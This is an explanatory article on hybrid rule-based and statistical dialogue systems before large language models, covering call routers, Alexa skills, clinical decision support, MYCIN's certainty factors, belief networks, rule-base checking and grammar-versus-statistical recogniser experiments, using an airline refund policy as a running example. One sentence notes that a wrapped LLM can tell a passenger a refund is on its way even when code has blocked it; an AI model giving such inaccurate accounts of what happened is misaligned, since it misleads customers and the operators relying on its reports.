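# Lessons from hybrid rule and statistical dialogue systems before large language models

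## How rules and learned components were combined

In a hybrid system, hand-written rules and a component learned from data together decide the output. The rules, called the rule layer, specify what must, may or must not happen under given conditions. The learned component may be a speech recogniser, a classifier that sorts requests into categories, or a large language model (LLM), which generates text and is trained on very large amounts of it. Engineers built hybrids for decades before LLMs existed. Rules gave an organisation control over what its service did, and learned components handled the variety of human speech better.

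Companies that use an LLM to serve customers now often add written instructions, scripted conversation flows, permission checks on actions such as payments, and filters on input and output. The older systems left a long record of how rules fail. Better learned components may fix the failures that came from weak speech recognition and similar problems, but other failures came from the rules themselves.

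### Four families of systems

An interactive voice response (IVR) system answers a company's phone line and asks callers to press a key or say a phrase. In the simplest systems, people wrote everything by hand, from the prompts to the destination for each key. Speech versions added a recogniser that engineers had trained on recordings, but the list of acceptable phrases and their meanings, called a grammar, was usually still written by hand. Wang, Deng and Acero report in *Semantic Frame Based Spoken Language Understanding* that most commercial systems worked this way, while most research systems learned from examples. The same grammar could both restrict the recogniser to expected word sequences and attach a meaning to each. Writing a good grammar was slow. Carnegie Mellon University's Phoenix system, which answered questions about air travel, needed about 13,000 grammar rules for that one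 subject.

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa combined rules and learned components more evenly. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes how outside developers could add functions, known as skills, to Alexa. The developer writes a list of intents (things a user may want), the slots that each intent needs (a date, a star sign) and some sample utterances. Amazon's software compiles the samples into a deterministic recogniser that covers every phrase on the list. It also trains a statistical model on the same samples to handle phrases that the developer didn't list. The speech recogniser also combines both approaches, using a grammar specific to the skill alongside a statistical language model, which estimates how likely word sequences are and shares data with other skills. More than 25,000 skills were in use by November 2017.

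Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians alerts or advice based on a patient's record, such as a warning that two drugs interact. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, separate knowledge-based systems, which apply hand-written IF-THEN rules, from systems that use machine learning or statistical pattern recognition. They wrote that the learned kind had "yet to reach widespread implementation". *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study protocol, reports that predictive models have since multiplied in health records, though some of these models are simple logical rules. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, combined both approaches in one system, with 44 rules about the individual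 patient, 1,129 rules about drug interactions, and a classifier that they developed on 75,200 prescriptions for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots.

An expert-system shell is a reusable program that applies any rule base loaded into it. It keeps the rules separate from the inference engine, the generic machinery that applies them to a case. Well-known expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s include MYCIN, for bacterial infections, and ONCOCIN, for cancer treatment. According to *Clinical decision support system RHINA in the diagnosis and treatment*, their quality depended much more on the knowledge than on the mechanism for using it. Some rule writers attached degrees of certainty to their rules, but these numbers came from experts' judgement rather than training.

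Many clinical systems and shells contained no trained model, so their history is evidence about rules and the people who work under them. It is only weak evidence about how rules and a learned component affect each other. The phone systems and voice assistants are better evidence on that question.

### From speech to reply

Suppose an airline has an operating policy of giving refunds within 24 hours of booking. A passenger phones and says, "I booked a flight last night and I want my money back." Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, review how a conventional system would process a sentence like this.

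A recogniser first turns the sound into text, with mistakes. Young and colleagues put the word error rate at 15% to 30% in many real settings, such as cars and public spaces, so the text might come out as "I looked at flight last night and I want my money back".

An interpreter then turns the text into a small data structure. In the format Wang and colleagues describe, the designer defines a set of frames, each with slots to fill. The interpreter picks the refund frame, puts yesterday's date in the booking date slot, and leaves the booking reference slot empty.

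The dialogue manager, the component that selects what the system says or does next, adds all this to its record of the conversation and chooses an action. Conventional systems used a flow chart to do this. If the caller wants a refund but hasn't given a booking reference, the manager asks for it. When the caller supplies it, the manager fetches the booking, finds that it is 20 hours old and approves the refund. If the interpreter has low confidence in its reading, the manager can ask the caller to confirm first. *Bootstrapping Spoken Dialog Systems with Data Reuse*, by Di Fabbrizio, Tur and Hakkani-Tür, explains that AT&T's phone system did so. A generator then puts the chosen action into words, and a synthesiser reads them out.

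A flow chart holds one version of what the caller wants, and a wrong version spoils every later step. Researchers therefore replaced it with a probability distribution over everything the caller might want, called a belief state. After the system takes action $a$ and receives a new recognition result $o'$, the belief $b$ changes by this formula:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o' \mid s', a)\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

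The sum gives the predicted probability of each possible state of the conversation, and the factor before it adjusts that probability by how likely the new result is in that state. As an invented example, suppose a caller wants either a refund or a rebooking and does not change her mind. The system starts at 50% for each. The recogniser outputs "refund" with probability 0.6 if she wants a refund and 0.2 if she wants to rebook. One such output raises the probability that she wants a refund to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%. The caller therefore makes progress by repeating herself, which a flow chart does not guarantee.

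Researchers also replaced the hand-drawn arrows with a learned control policy, which maps the state of the conversation to the next action. Despite the shared word, this is different from an operating policy, which managers write.

### One refund request, three systems

In a touch-tone system with no components learned from data, the passenger hears "for new bookings press 1, for changes press 2, for cancellations press 3, for anything else press 0". The menu's writer had to guess which option she would choose, and not everyone who wants money back thinks of it as cancelling. *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing*, a Speech Technology article by Bernhard Suhm of BBN Technologies, gives a similar example from customer service. Some customers who want to disconnect a service they can no longer afford will pick "moving", and others will pick "other". If the passenger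 presses 3 and enters her booking reference, a program compares two timestamps and approves or refuses the refund.

A statistical call router asks an open question and classifies the answer. Riccardi, Gorin and colleagues at AT&T built an early one, described in *A Spoken Language System for Automated Call Routing*. They collected 10,000 replies to the question "How may I help you?", had labellers sort them into 14 call types plus "other", and trained on 8,000 of them. The recogniser got only about half the words right, but a router needs only a few telling fragments, such as "money back", to pick a destination. *Vector-Based Natural Language Call Routing* (1999) describes another router, which learned from hand-routed calls. With a statistical router, designers no longer have to foresee the passenger's exact wording. The 24-hour test is still a comparison of timestamps in code behind the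 router, as it was in the touch-tone version.

A wrapped LLM reads the whole request, asks for the booking reference in its own words and calls the airline's booking software to look up the record. The airline can now put its operating policy in two places. It can write "refunds only within 24 hours of booking" into the model's instructions, or a programmer can add a timestamp check to the code that issues refunds, where nothing said in the conversation can change it. A careful airline does both, but even when the code blocks a payment, the model can still tell the passenger that the payment is on its way.

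### Where a rule can stand

Some rules act before the learned component. Alexa's deterministic recogniser effectively works this way. It gives any phrase on the developer's list the listed meaning, so the statistical model matters only for other phrases.

Other rules limit what the learned component may choose. In a speech recogniser, a grammar rules out every word sequence that its author did not include. Later, in the dialogue manager, hand-written rules can determine which actions are acceptable, and a learned controller chooses among them.

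A rule may also override the learned output. In the simplest version, used by Jeong and colleagues, the system sets a prescription's risk to 1 if any rule flags it and otherwise uses the classifier's probability. The classifier can therefore add warnings that the rules missed but cannot remove any that they raised, so adding it does not eliminate the rules' needless alerts.

Rules serve as a fallback when the learned component fails or has too little confidence. Riccardi and colleagues sent rejected calls to a human agent and counted each needless rejection as a missed chance to automate. The designer sets the confidence threshold, and raising it sends more callers to staff but fewer to the wrong place.

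The least visible position is inside the training data. Schapire (2013), in *Advances in Boosting*, describes an AT&T help desk whose builders needed a classifier before they had enough calls to train one. An expert wrote a rule $p$ that gave, for each utterance $x$, a guessed probability that it belonged to a certain call type. The classifier gives utterance $i$ a score $f_i$, which converts to a probability $q_i = 1/(1+e^{-f_i})$. Training looked for scores that made this quantity small:

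$$-\sum_{i \in \text{yes}} \ln q_i \;-\; \sum_{i \in \text{no}} \ln(1-q_i) \;+\; \eta \sum_{\text{all } i} \mathrm{RE}(p_i \,\|\, q_i)$$

Here "yes" stands for the utterances that human labellers assigned to the call type, "no" for the other labelled ones, and $p_i$ for the expert's guess about utterance $i$. The two sums of logarithms penalise disagreement with the labellers. The last sum uses relative entropy (RE), a measure of how far apart two probabilities are, to penalise distance from the expert's guess, and $\eta$ sets how much the guess counts. The data can therefore correct the guess but not override it. Di Fabbrizio and colleagues report that AT&T also used such rules to cover rare call types and to bias the classifier on chosen ones. The drawback is that an expert's mistake becomes part of the trained classifier, where nobody can find it by reading the rules.

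A wrapper around an LLM offers the same positions. For the airline they might look like this:

| Position of the rule | Counterpart in the wrapper |
|---|---|
| Before the learned component | An input filter sends messages that mention a lawsuit straight to staff |
| Limiting its choices | A scripted flow allows only "ask for the reference", "look up the booking" or "hand over" as next steps |
| Overriding its output | A permission check blocks a refund on a booking older than 24 hours; an output filter replaces a reply that promises one |
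| Fallback | After two failed look-ups, code transfers the passenger to an agent |
| Supplying training labels | Developers produce sample conversations that break the 24-hour rule and train a checking model on them |

Written instructions to an LLM do not fit neatly into any of these rows. They are meant to limit the model's choices, as a grammar limits a recogniser, but they do so only as far as the model follows them. In the older systems a program executed the rules, whereas an LLM is a learned component that has to interpret them, and tests of wrappers are needed to find out how reliably it does so.

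### Brittle coverage, rule conflict and gaming

The coverage of a rule layer is the set of inputs for which it has an applicable case. Coverage is brittle when the system fails abruptly on an input just outside what the rule writer foresaw. Suppose an airline moves a flight by nine hours, three days after a passenger booked it, and she asks for a refund. The rule writer intended the 24-hour rule for passengers who change their minds and wrote nothing about schedule changes by the airline. The touch-tone menu has no key for her case except the catch-all 0, and if she presses 3 for cancellations, the program refuses the refund because the booking is three days old. The router classifies her request as an ordinary refund, and the code behind it refuses the request for the same reason.

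In such cases, a system may fail to cover the user's wording or have no rule for the situation. Learned components help mainly with wording, and older ones did so unevenly. Suhm found that a router with more than 40 call reasons was right at least half the time on nearly all of the ten most frequent, but its accuracy on rare ones could be very low. An LLM should have little trouble with the wording of the timetable complaint, but it still has no rule for the situation, so it must refuse, improvise or hand over. Clinical rules have similar gaps. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert that prompted vaccination after removal of the spleen and depended on an entry in the patient's problem list. Of patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", 71% had no such entry.

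A rule conflict arises when two rules apply and require incompatible outcomes. For example, an airline might have one rule that allows refunds for recent purchases and another that makes promotional fares non-refundable. A passenger who bought a promotional fare three hours ago qualifies for a refund under the first rule but not under the second. In a flow chart, the order of the boxes determines which rule takes precedence, perhaps without anyone having noticed the conflict. If an LLM's instructions contain both rules without ranking them, the model chooses between them, and it may not choose the same way in every conversation.

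Gaming means changing what one says or enters so that a rule gives the wanted result, without meeting the rule's purpose. For example, thirty hours after booking, a passenger moves her flight by a day, receives a new booking timestamp, then cancels and collects the refund. All three systems allow this if the code reads the latest timestamp. With an LLM, she can also simply claim that she booked this morning if nobody has connected the check to the booking record. A caller who says "refund" because the grammar lacks "money back" is not gaming, because the rule is meant to handle her request. A clinician who openly dismisses an alert is overriding it, whereas one who enters a false body weight to prevent the alert is gaming. Tighter rules against gaming tend to produce over-blocking, the refusal of acceptable requests.

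### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal analysis derives consequences from stated assumptions, so it can prove that two rules conflict or that a method of combining them yields contradictory numbers. It can't show how often real users run into these problems.

Experiments can compare designs on equal tasks, which is seldom possible in live services. However, participants pursue goals set by the experimenter, and a volunteer with an imaginary booking cannot gain money by exploiting the refund rule. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments suggesting that enough paid online participants match laboratory quality, but Young and colleagues worry about these participants' motivation and cite evidence that they rate their own conversations inaccurately. According to Di Fabbrizio and colleagues, people answer a machine's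 prompt in noticeably different language than they use to answer a human's. The speakers in the 10,000 AT&T recordings were all talking to human agents, so accuracy on those recordings is only a rough guide to accuracy on a live automated line.

Records from deployed systems come from people with real goals, but those goals are hard to recover. When asked whether the system gave them everything they wanted, many callers say yes out of politeness, as Young and colleagues point out, and others say no because they expected the impossible. Suhm adds that statistics from each group of agents miss callers who got lost before reaching an agent. Field studies in hospitals have a similar problem. *Engaging Hospital Staff* cites research in which clinicians ignore or override between 49% and 96% of alerts, but that rate alone doesn't show whether the alerts were bad or the clinicians were tired.

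Case histories follow one system for years, so they can reveal problems that develop slowly, such as a rule base that grows too large for its maintainers to manage. They are also a biased sample, because people write up the systems that lasted or that failed memorably. Tests of LLM wrappers study the technology in question, but each score applies only to one model, wrapper and set of prompts, and a new model can make it obsolete within months.

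## What formal analysis says about combining rules

Every expert-system shell has a procedure for choosing among rules that apply at the same time. It would therefore always reach an answer when the airline's rules on recent bookings and promotional fares conflict, but that answer may not be the one the airline wanted.

### How a shell chooses among rules

A shell compares the conditions of every rule with the facts it holds, picks one of the rules whose conditions are all true, carries out its action, and repeats the process with the changed facts. Programmers call the choice of rule conflict resolution. *KR & R* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) lists several common criteria, including the order in which the author wrote the rules, specificity (prefer the rule with the more detailed conditions) and recency (prefer the rule that uses the newest fact).

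The shell CLIPS orders rules first by a numerical priority that programmers can give each rule. It then orders rules of equal priority by one of seven strategies, according to *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, a section of the CLIPS programming guide. If two rules are still tied, their order is arbitrary, and programmers should not rely on it.

The passenger who bought a promotional fare three hours ago meets the conditions of both of the airline's rules:

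- IF the booking is less than 24 hours old THEN approve the refund.
- IF the fare is promotional THEN refuse the refund.

Both rules apply only while a request is undecided, so whichever fires first settles it. The outcome then depends on the settings:

| Setting in CLIPS | Result |
|---|---|
| The author gave the promotional-fare rule a higher priority | Refused |
| Newest first; the program looks up the booking time, then the fare | Refused |
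| Newest first; the program looks up the fare, then the booking time | Approved |
| Most specific first; both rules make the same number of comparisons | The order of the look-ups decides |
| Most specific first, after someone adds "and the passenger has not checked in" to the 24-hour rule | Approved |

In the last row, the programmer added a condition to make refunds slightly harder to get, but it also made the refund rule more specific, so that rule now overrides the promotional-fare rule.

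Preferring the more specific rule works well for true exceptions. In an example from Brachman and Levesque, birds can fly under one rule, and penguins cannot under a narrower one. All penguins are birds, so the narrower rule should take precedence. Recent bookings and promotional fares only overlap, and counting the comparisons in each rule does not show which rule matters more to the airline. Somebody has to notice the conflict and record a decision as an explicit priority.

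Other shells also leave the ordering to the author. In the LispWorks shell, the author lists the tie-breakers and the shell applies them from left to right. The *CLIPS User's Guide* warns that a system may run inefficiently or even incorrectly under settings other than its developer's. It also recommends writing an ordinary sequential program instead if the author can arrange for only one rule to apply at a time. Overlapping rules were therefore a normal part of the method, and the ordering was part of the airline's policy even though it appeared in neither rule.

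### MYCIN's certainty factors

When several rules support the same conclusion, it can make more sense to add up their support than to pick one. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed certainty factors for this purpose in the mid-1970s, for the medical system MYCIN. According to Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model*, they hoped to avoid the simple form of Bayes' theorem that medical programs used at the time. That form unrealistically assumed that the patient had exactly one of the listed diseases and that, once the disease was known, each symptom was independent of the others.

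With certainty factors, an expert attaches a number between −1 and 1 to each rule. The number represents how much the evidence changes belief in the conclusion, with positive numbers for support and negative ones for evidence against. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors $x$ and $y$, their combined factor is

$$x + y(1-x)$$

The second rule closes a fraction $y$ of the gap to 1 that the first one left, and the order of the rules doesn't affect the result. Two rules of 0.6 give 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84, and a third raises the total to 0.936.

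The formula has no input for where the evidence came from. Heckerman illustrates this with news reports of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, an example he takes from Max Henrion. Suppose radio and television both report thousands of deaths, and each report supports the claim with a factor of 0.6. The combined factor is 0.84. If it turns out that both stations were repeating the same source, there is only one piece of evidence and the factor should fall to 0.6, but the formula still gives 0.84.

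To see how large the error is, it helps to translate the factors into probabilities. Heckerman showed that a positive certainty factor can be read as a disguised likelihood ratio $\lambda$, which compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

$$\mathrm{CF} = \frac{\lambda - 1}{\lambda}$$

A factor of 0.6 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Under Bayes' theorem, the ratios for independent pieces of evidence are multiplied, and 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, which corresponds to a factor of exactly 0.84. If a claim starts with a probability of 20%, one report raises it to 38%, and two independent reports raise it to 61%. If both reports came from one source, the probability should stay at 38%, but the rule system still combines them as if they were independent, which corresponds to 61%.

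The formula for combining certainty factors is correct when the pieces of evidence are independent, both among cases where the hypothesis is true and among cases where it is false. This is a stronger assumption than that of simple Bayes, which requires independence only within each disease, even though certainty factors were meant to avoid the assumptions of simple Bayes.

By 1976, Adams had derived much of MYCIN's arithmetic from probability theory in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. Adams also pointed out that MYCIN ranked hypotheses by their certainty factors, although these measure changes in belief. Suppose evidence raises the probability of one disease from 80% to 90% and of another from 20% to 80%. Their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so MYCIN would rank the less likely disease higher. In *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial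 Intelligence*, written in the 1980s, Horvitz and Heckerman (2014) report that MYCIN's experts ended up estimating how likely a disease was given the evidence, and the program then combined these estimates as if they were changes in belief. The diagnostic system INTERNIST-1 had the same problem with a different scoring scheme.

### Modular in form but rarely in meaning

In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a 1986 paper released online later, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) traced these problems to a popular selling point of rules, that developers could supposedly add or delete one without revising the others. They distinguished syntactic modularity, which means the program still runs after such a change, from semantic modularity, which means the remaining rules are still valid.

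All the rules in such systems have syntactic modularity. Rules of pure logic also have semantic modularity, unless someone adds a contradictory rule. For example, "If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect" remains true whatever else the program learns. Uncertain rules may lack semantic modularity, because how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion can depend on what else is known.

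To state this precisely, let $\mathrm{CF}(H,E,e)$ be the correct factor for the rule "IF $E$ THEN $H$" when the system already has other information $e$. Semantic modularity requires

$$\mathrm{CF}(H,E,e) = \mathrm{CF}(H,E,\varnothing)$$

for every hypothesis $H$ and piece of evidence $E$ in the rule base, and for any $e$ that might be known when $E$ arrives. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for no other information. MYCIN stored a single number for each rule, so it assumed this equation everywhere.

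The equation fails even in a simple game with three urns. One urn contains a white ball and a black ball, one contains only white balls, and one contains only black balls. A player receives an urn at random, draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. One possible rule is "IF the ball is black THEN this is the mixed urn". If the first ball is black, the probability of the mixed urn stays at one third, so the correct factor is 0. If the first ball is white and the second is black, the urn must be the mixed one. The correct factor for the second draw is then 1, so no single number works for both situations.

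Heckerman and Horvitz added the other properties that MYCIN's designers wanted, such as the irrelevance of the order in which evidence arrives. When several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis, semantic modularity then holds only if

$$P(E \mid H, e) = P(E \mid H) \quad\text{and}\quad P(E \mid \text{not } H, e) = P(E \mid \text{not } H)$$

In words, once we know whether $H$ is true, the other evidence about $H$ must not help to predict $E$. This is harder to satisfy when $H$ is false. "Not the mixed urn" covers both the all-white and the all-black urn, so a white draw changes what to expect from the next draw. The same problem arises whenever there are more than two mutually exclusive hypotheses, as in almost any medical diagnosis. Rules then cannot use several pieces of evidence to update all the hypotheses consistently.

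A second restriction is that, in most circumstances, one piece of evidence cannot bear on two hypotheses if other evidence bears on them too. Heckerman and Horvitz illustrate this with a story by Kim and Pearl in which a neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Holmes remembers that an earthquake set off the alarm last time, and on the drive home he hears a radio report of an earthquake. The alarm now supports the burglary hypothesis much less, so the rule "IF alarm THEN burglary" needs a different number after the broadcast.

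Heckerman and Horvitz show in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* that rules can still give the right answers if a programmer writes a separate rule for nearly every combination of observations, such as "phone call and no radio report". The number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of clues. In the Holmes example, adding the clue that it is April 1, when the neighbour may be playing a joke, doubles the number of rules. Heckerman and Horvitz knew of no way of adding uncertainty to rules that avoided similar limits.

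### Belief networks as the remedy

Heckerman and Horvitz recommended replacing the rules with belief networks, also known as Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of direct dependencies, in which each node is an uncertain quantity. An arrow from A to B means that the probability of B may depend on A, and a missing arrow represents an assumption of independence. In Holmes's network, arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to the phone call, and from the earthquake to the radio report.

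The expert gives each node a table of probabilities, one for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it (its "parents"). The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Every other probability follows from this formula. Heckerman's article on certainty factors gives a full set of numbers for the story, including prior probabilities of 1 in 10,000 for a burglary and 3 in 10,000 for an earthquake. With those numbers, the probability of a burglary rises to about 94 in 10,000 once Holmes knows that the alarm has sounded, and falls to about 8 in 10,000 when he hears the radio report. Nobody has to write a rule about alarms and radio reports together. Adding a node for the common source, with arrows to both broadcasts, solves the Chernobyl problem in a similar way.

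Belief networks keep a weaker, local kind of modularity. To include the April Fool's joke, the expert adds a node, decides which arrows it needs, and re-estimates tables only for nodes whose incoming arrows have changed, which in this case is just the phone call.

The method has drawbacks. With yes-or-no quantities, each extra arrow into a node doubles the size of its table. The expert also has to think of the dependency, since a network without a node for the common news source would overcount the reports just as MYCIN would. Even so, Shortliffe, one of the inventors of certainty factors, came to favour networks. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman argue that networks overcome many of the older method's limitations.

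### Whether the errors mattered in practice

Despite these objections, Adams accepted that MYCIN worked. He thought it probably avoided problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and he doubted that the same model would work as well in many other fields.

Another defence of MYCIN's formula comes from psychology. *Managing Uncertainty in Rule Based Cognitive Models* (2013) describes experiments in which people rated how certain a conclusion was when two rules supported it, and the formula fitted their ratings well. This supports using the formula to imitate an expert, but it's weaker evidence that the conclusions are accurate, because people can double-count evidence too.

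The best direct comparison comes from Pathfinder, a system for diagnosing lymph node diseases from biopsies. In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, Heckerman (2019) recalls that the project began in 1983 with a rule-based program and later tried several ways of handling uncertainty. The team switched to simple Bayes without telling the pathologist who had supplied the program's knowledge. After running several cases, he asked, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

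*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013) reports a formal experiment from the 1980s using Pathfinder, which covered 51 diseases and more than 130 features of the tissue and the patient. The three methods were simple Bayes, the odds-likelihood method, which combines evidence in essentially the same way as certainty factors, and a rough adaptation of the Dempster–Shafer theory of belief, a rival to probability theory. All three used the same probability estimates from the same expert, so only the arithmetic differed. A trainee pathologist recorded the features of 26 biopsies. Heckerman dropped two cases because the expert found the recorded features confusing and two of the methods gave every disease a belief of zero.

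The expert rated how well each method's output matched his own beliefs, from 0 to 10. Simple Bayes averaged 8.52, odds-likelihood 7.33 and the Dempster–Shafer adaptation 0.03. Heckerman treated the difference between the first two as significant at the 0.07 level.

He also measured the harm the resulting diagnoses would do, since confusing two diseases with the same treatment is harmless but missing Hodgkin's disease can be fatal. He measured it in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. Compared with the best possible diagnosis, simple Bayes and odds-likelihood each added 831 micromorts to the average patient's risk. Both gave the best diagnosis in 17 of the 24 cases. The Dempster–Shafer adaptation added 10,587 micromorts, roughly an extra 1% chance of death.

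According to Heckerman's book, simple Bayes diagnosed more accurately than both rivals. The expert's ratings support that, but the diagnoses from simple Bayes were no less harmful than those from the odds-likelihood method. Certainty-factor arithmetic distorted the probabilities without making the decisions measurably worse, at least in this field. In five of the 24 cases, the expert preferred the odds-likelihood output. Heckerman's explanation is that both methods double-counted related features, but the odds-likelihood method also blurred differences between diseases, which partly cancelled the resulting overconfidence.

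The experiment was limited because one expert supplied the knowledge, the ratings and the judgements of harm. The team had also already merged the most closely related features, which removed much of the dependence that causes trouble, and the experiment did not include a belief network. Still, the Dempster–Shafer result shows that the choice of method can matter a great deal, and the experiment also shows that a theoretical flaw can be nearly harmless.

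### Checking a rule base for gaps and contradictions

If rules can interact in unexpected ways, developers need a way to find the interactions before users do. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, first published in 1982, built an automatic checker for the cancer-treatment system ONCOCIN. It looked for four faults:

- conflict between two rules;
- redundancy, where two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result;
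- subsumption, where two rules give the same result but one has extra conditions;
- missing rules, where a situation calls for a conclusion and no rule supplies it.

Redundancy may sound harmless, but in a system with certainty factors two copies of a rule count the same evidence twice.

The checker first grouped all rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one course of chemotherapy. It listed every condition in those rules and made a table with a row for each combination of values. Then it looked for rows with no rule or more than one. In one example, three conditions with two values each gave eight rows, and the checker found two redundant rules, two conflicting rules and two rows without a rule. For a missing rule, it could draft the conditions in English and leave the dose for the cancer specialist to fill in.

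Suwa and colleagues ran the checker while building ONCOCIN. They report, without giving counts, that it found rules the specialist had overlooked, as well as conflicts, most of them caused by assigning a rule to the wrong context. A person still had to review the results, because some empty rows described impossible patients, such as pregnant men. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later program, written for a shell from Lockheed, that also detected rules that led back to each other in a circle.

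For the airline's two refund rules, the table would have four rows:

| Booked within 24 hours? | Promotional fare? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Conflict: one rule approves, the other refuses |
| Yes | No | Approve |
| No | Yes | Refuse |
| No | No | Missing rule |

The check is useful because it finds the conflict before a passenger runs into it, and shows that nobody wrote a rule for older bookings at ordinary fares. But it would miss the case of the passenger whose flight the airline moved by nine hours. Neither rule mentions schedule changes, so the table has no column for them and her case falls into an existing row. The check can also miss important values of a condition that the rules do mention. If they mention only the first cycle of chemotherapy, the table distinguishes "1" from "other", and a special problem in the fifth cycle stays hidden. A rule base can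 therefore pass the check and still have brittle coverage, because the check covers only conditions that the rule writers thought to name.

### Rules triggered by a classifier's score

Many hybrid systems have rules that depend on a learned component's output. Heckerman and Horvitz wrote about experts' rules, so applying their argument to such systems is an inference.

The argument doesn't apply to a rule that reads a reliable fact. If the code takes the booking time from the airline's records, the comparison with 24 hours gives the same answer whatever else is known. The argument does apply to a rule such as "IF the fraud score is above 0.9 THEN block the refund". A program can check the score with complete certainty, but the airline cares about fraud, and what the score implies about fraud depends on other information. The rule is therefore modular only as a statement about scores, not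 as a statement about fraud. Suppose the classifier reacted to an unfamiliar payment card, and an employee has already confirmed that the card belongs to the passenger. The score is unchanged, but most of the reason for blocking the refund has gone.

Correlated evidence can also cause errors in systems without certainty factors, when the designer makes the same assumption of independence. Suppose two fraud classifiers each wrongly flag 5% of honest passengers, and the airline blocks a refund only if both flag the passenger. If their mistakes were independent, the airline would block refunds for 0.25% of honest passengers. If the classifiers learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, it could block refunds for as many as 5%, twenty times as many as expected.

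Replacing rules with probabilities doesn't by itself remove the independence assumption. In the earlier belief-state example, the recogniser returned "refund" twice, and the system's confidence rose from 50% to 75% and then to 90%. That calculation treats the recogniser's errors as independent. If the recogniser consistently mishears this caller's "rebook" as "refund", the second result adds no information and the confidence should stay at 75%.

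Uncertain scores also weaken the completeness check. Suwa and colleagues point out that the rows of their table exclude one another only because every value in ONCOCIN is known with certainty. A classifier might give a 55% probability to a refund request and 45% to a rebooking, so that rules from two rows could apply. A threshold forces the case into a single row, but the table is then complete only for the classifier's labels, and the system applies the wrong rule when a caller's request is mislabelled.

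## Experiments comparing hand-written grammars with statistical recognisers

To measure how often people say things the rule writer did not foresee, researchers have to record them talking, because a completeness check cannot show this. In the 2000s several teams made such recordings and ran them through both a recogniser with a hand-written grammar and a statistical one.

When a user says something outside the grammar, a grammar-based recogniser returns the closest sentence the grammar allows or rejects the utterance. A statistical recogniser scores each word based on the one or two before it, so it can output almost any combination of the words in its vocabulary. A second program then searches that output for phrases it can interpret.

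### A voice-controlled house

*Comparing grammar-based and robust approaches to speech understanding* (Knight, Gorrell and colleagues, 2001) tested a hand-written grammar against a statistical recogniser in a simulated house, where users gave commands such as "turn off the light in the bathroom". The statistical version understood people considerably better when they spoke freely. With trained users, who knew which phrases worked, the two versions were about equally accurate at filling slots.

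Later accounts by members of the team favour the grammar a little more. Gorrell (2003) reports in *Using Statistical Language Modelling to Identify New Vocabulary* that the grammar-based recogniser got more words wrong (31% against 25%) but misunderstood fewer utterances (40% against 44%). Rayner, Bouillon and colleagues (2004) recall in *Comparing Rule-Based and Statistical Approaches to Speech Understanding* that the statistical version made considerably more errors of meaning with experienced users. The accounts agree that the statistical version was better for newcomers, although both versions worked poorly for them.

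In Gorrell's own experiment, the test recordings contained 449 words outside the grammar's vocabulary. At a commonly used confidence threshold, the grammar-based recogniser accepted utterances containing 219 of them, almost half. Some of those utterances may still have led to the right action, since an unknown word doesn't always matter. But when speakers go outside the grammar, the recogniser evidently often gives a confident answer instead of rejecting the utterance, and a fallback triggered by low confidence would miss those cases.

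### Two recognisers from the same sentences

Rayner, Bouillon and colleagues criticised the house experiment on two main grounds in *A Methodology for Comparing Grammar-Based and Robust Approaches to Speech Understanding* (2005). Nobody could say exactly what data had gone into the hand-written grammar, so the comparison may have been unequal. The scoring also counted a missing "the" as a misunderstanding, although "switch off kitchen light" and "switch off the kitchen light" had the same effect.

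The new experiment used MedSLT, a program that translates a doctor's spoken questions for a patient who speaks another language. The team built both recognisers from the same 575 sentences about headaches. For the grammar-based recogniser, software took a general hand-written grammar of English, kept only the parts those sentences needed, and estimated how likely each remaining rule was. For the statistical recogniser, the team used the sentences to estimate how likely different word sequences were, and wrote phrase-spotting rules to interpret the output.

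Twelve native English speakers each read out ten sentences that the grammar covered. They then took the role of a doctor and questioned a team member who pretended to have one of eight kinds of headache. Half the speakers used the grammar-based version and half the statistical one, and the team later ran all 870 utterances through both. To test understanding, the system translated its interpretation back into English, and a judge decided whether the result was an acceptable paraphrase of what the speaker had said.

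| | In coverage (417 utterances) | Out of coverage (453) | All (870) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong words, grammar | 5.7% | 57.5% | 34.3% |
| Wrong words, statistical | 12.7% | 47.8% | 31.6% |
| Wrong meaning, grammar | 18.5% | 87.9% | 54.6% |
| Wrong meaning, statistical | 28.1% | 89.0% | 59.8% |

The overall rates of misunderstanding are weighted averages of the other two columns:

$$\text{grammar: } \tfrac{417}{870}\times 18.5\% + \tfrac{453}{870}\times 87.9\% = 54.6\%$$

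$$\text{statistical: } \tfrac{417}{870}\times 28.1\% + \tfrac{453}{870}\times 89.0\% = 59.8\%$$

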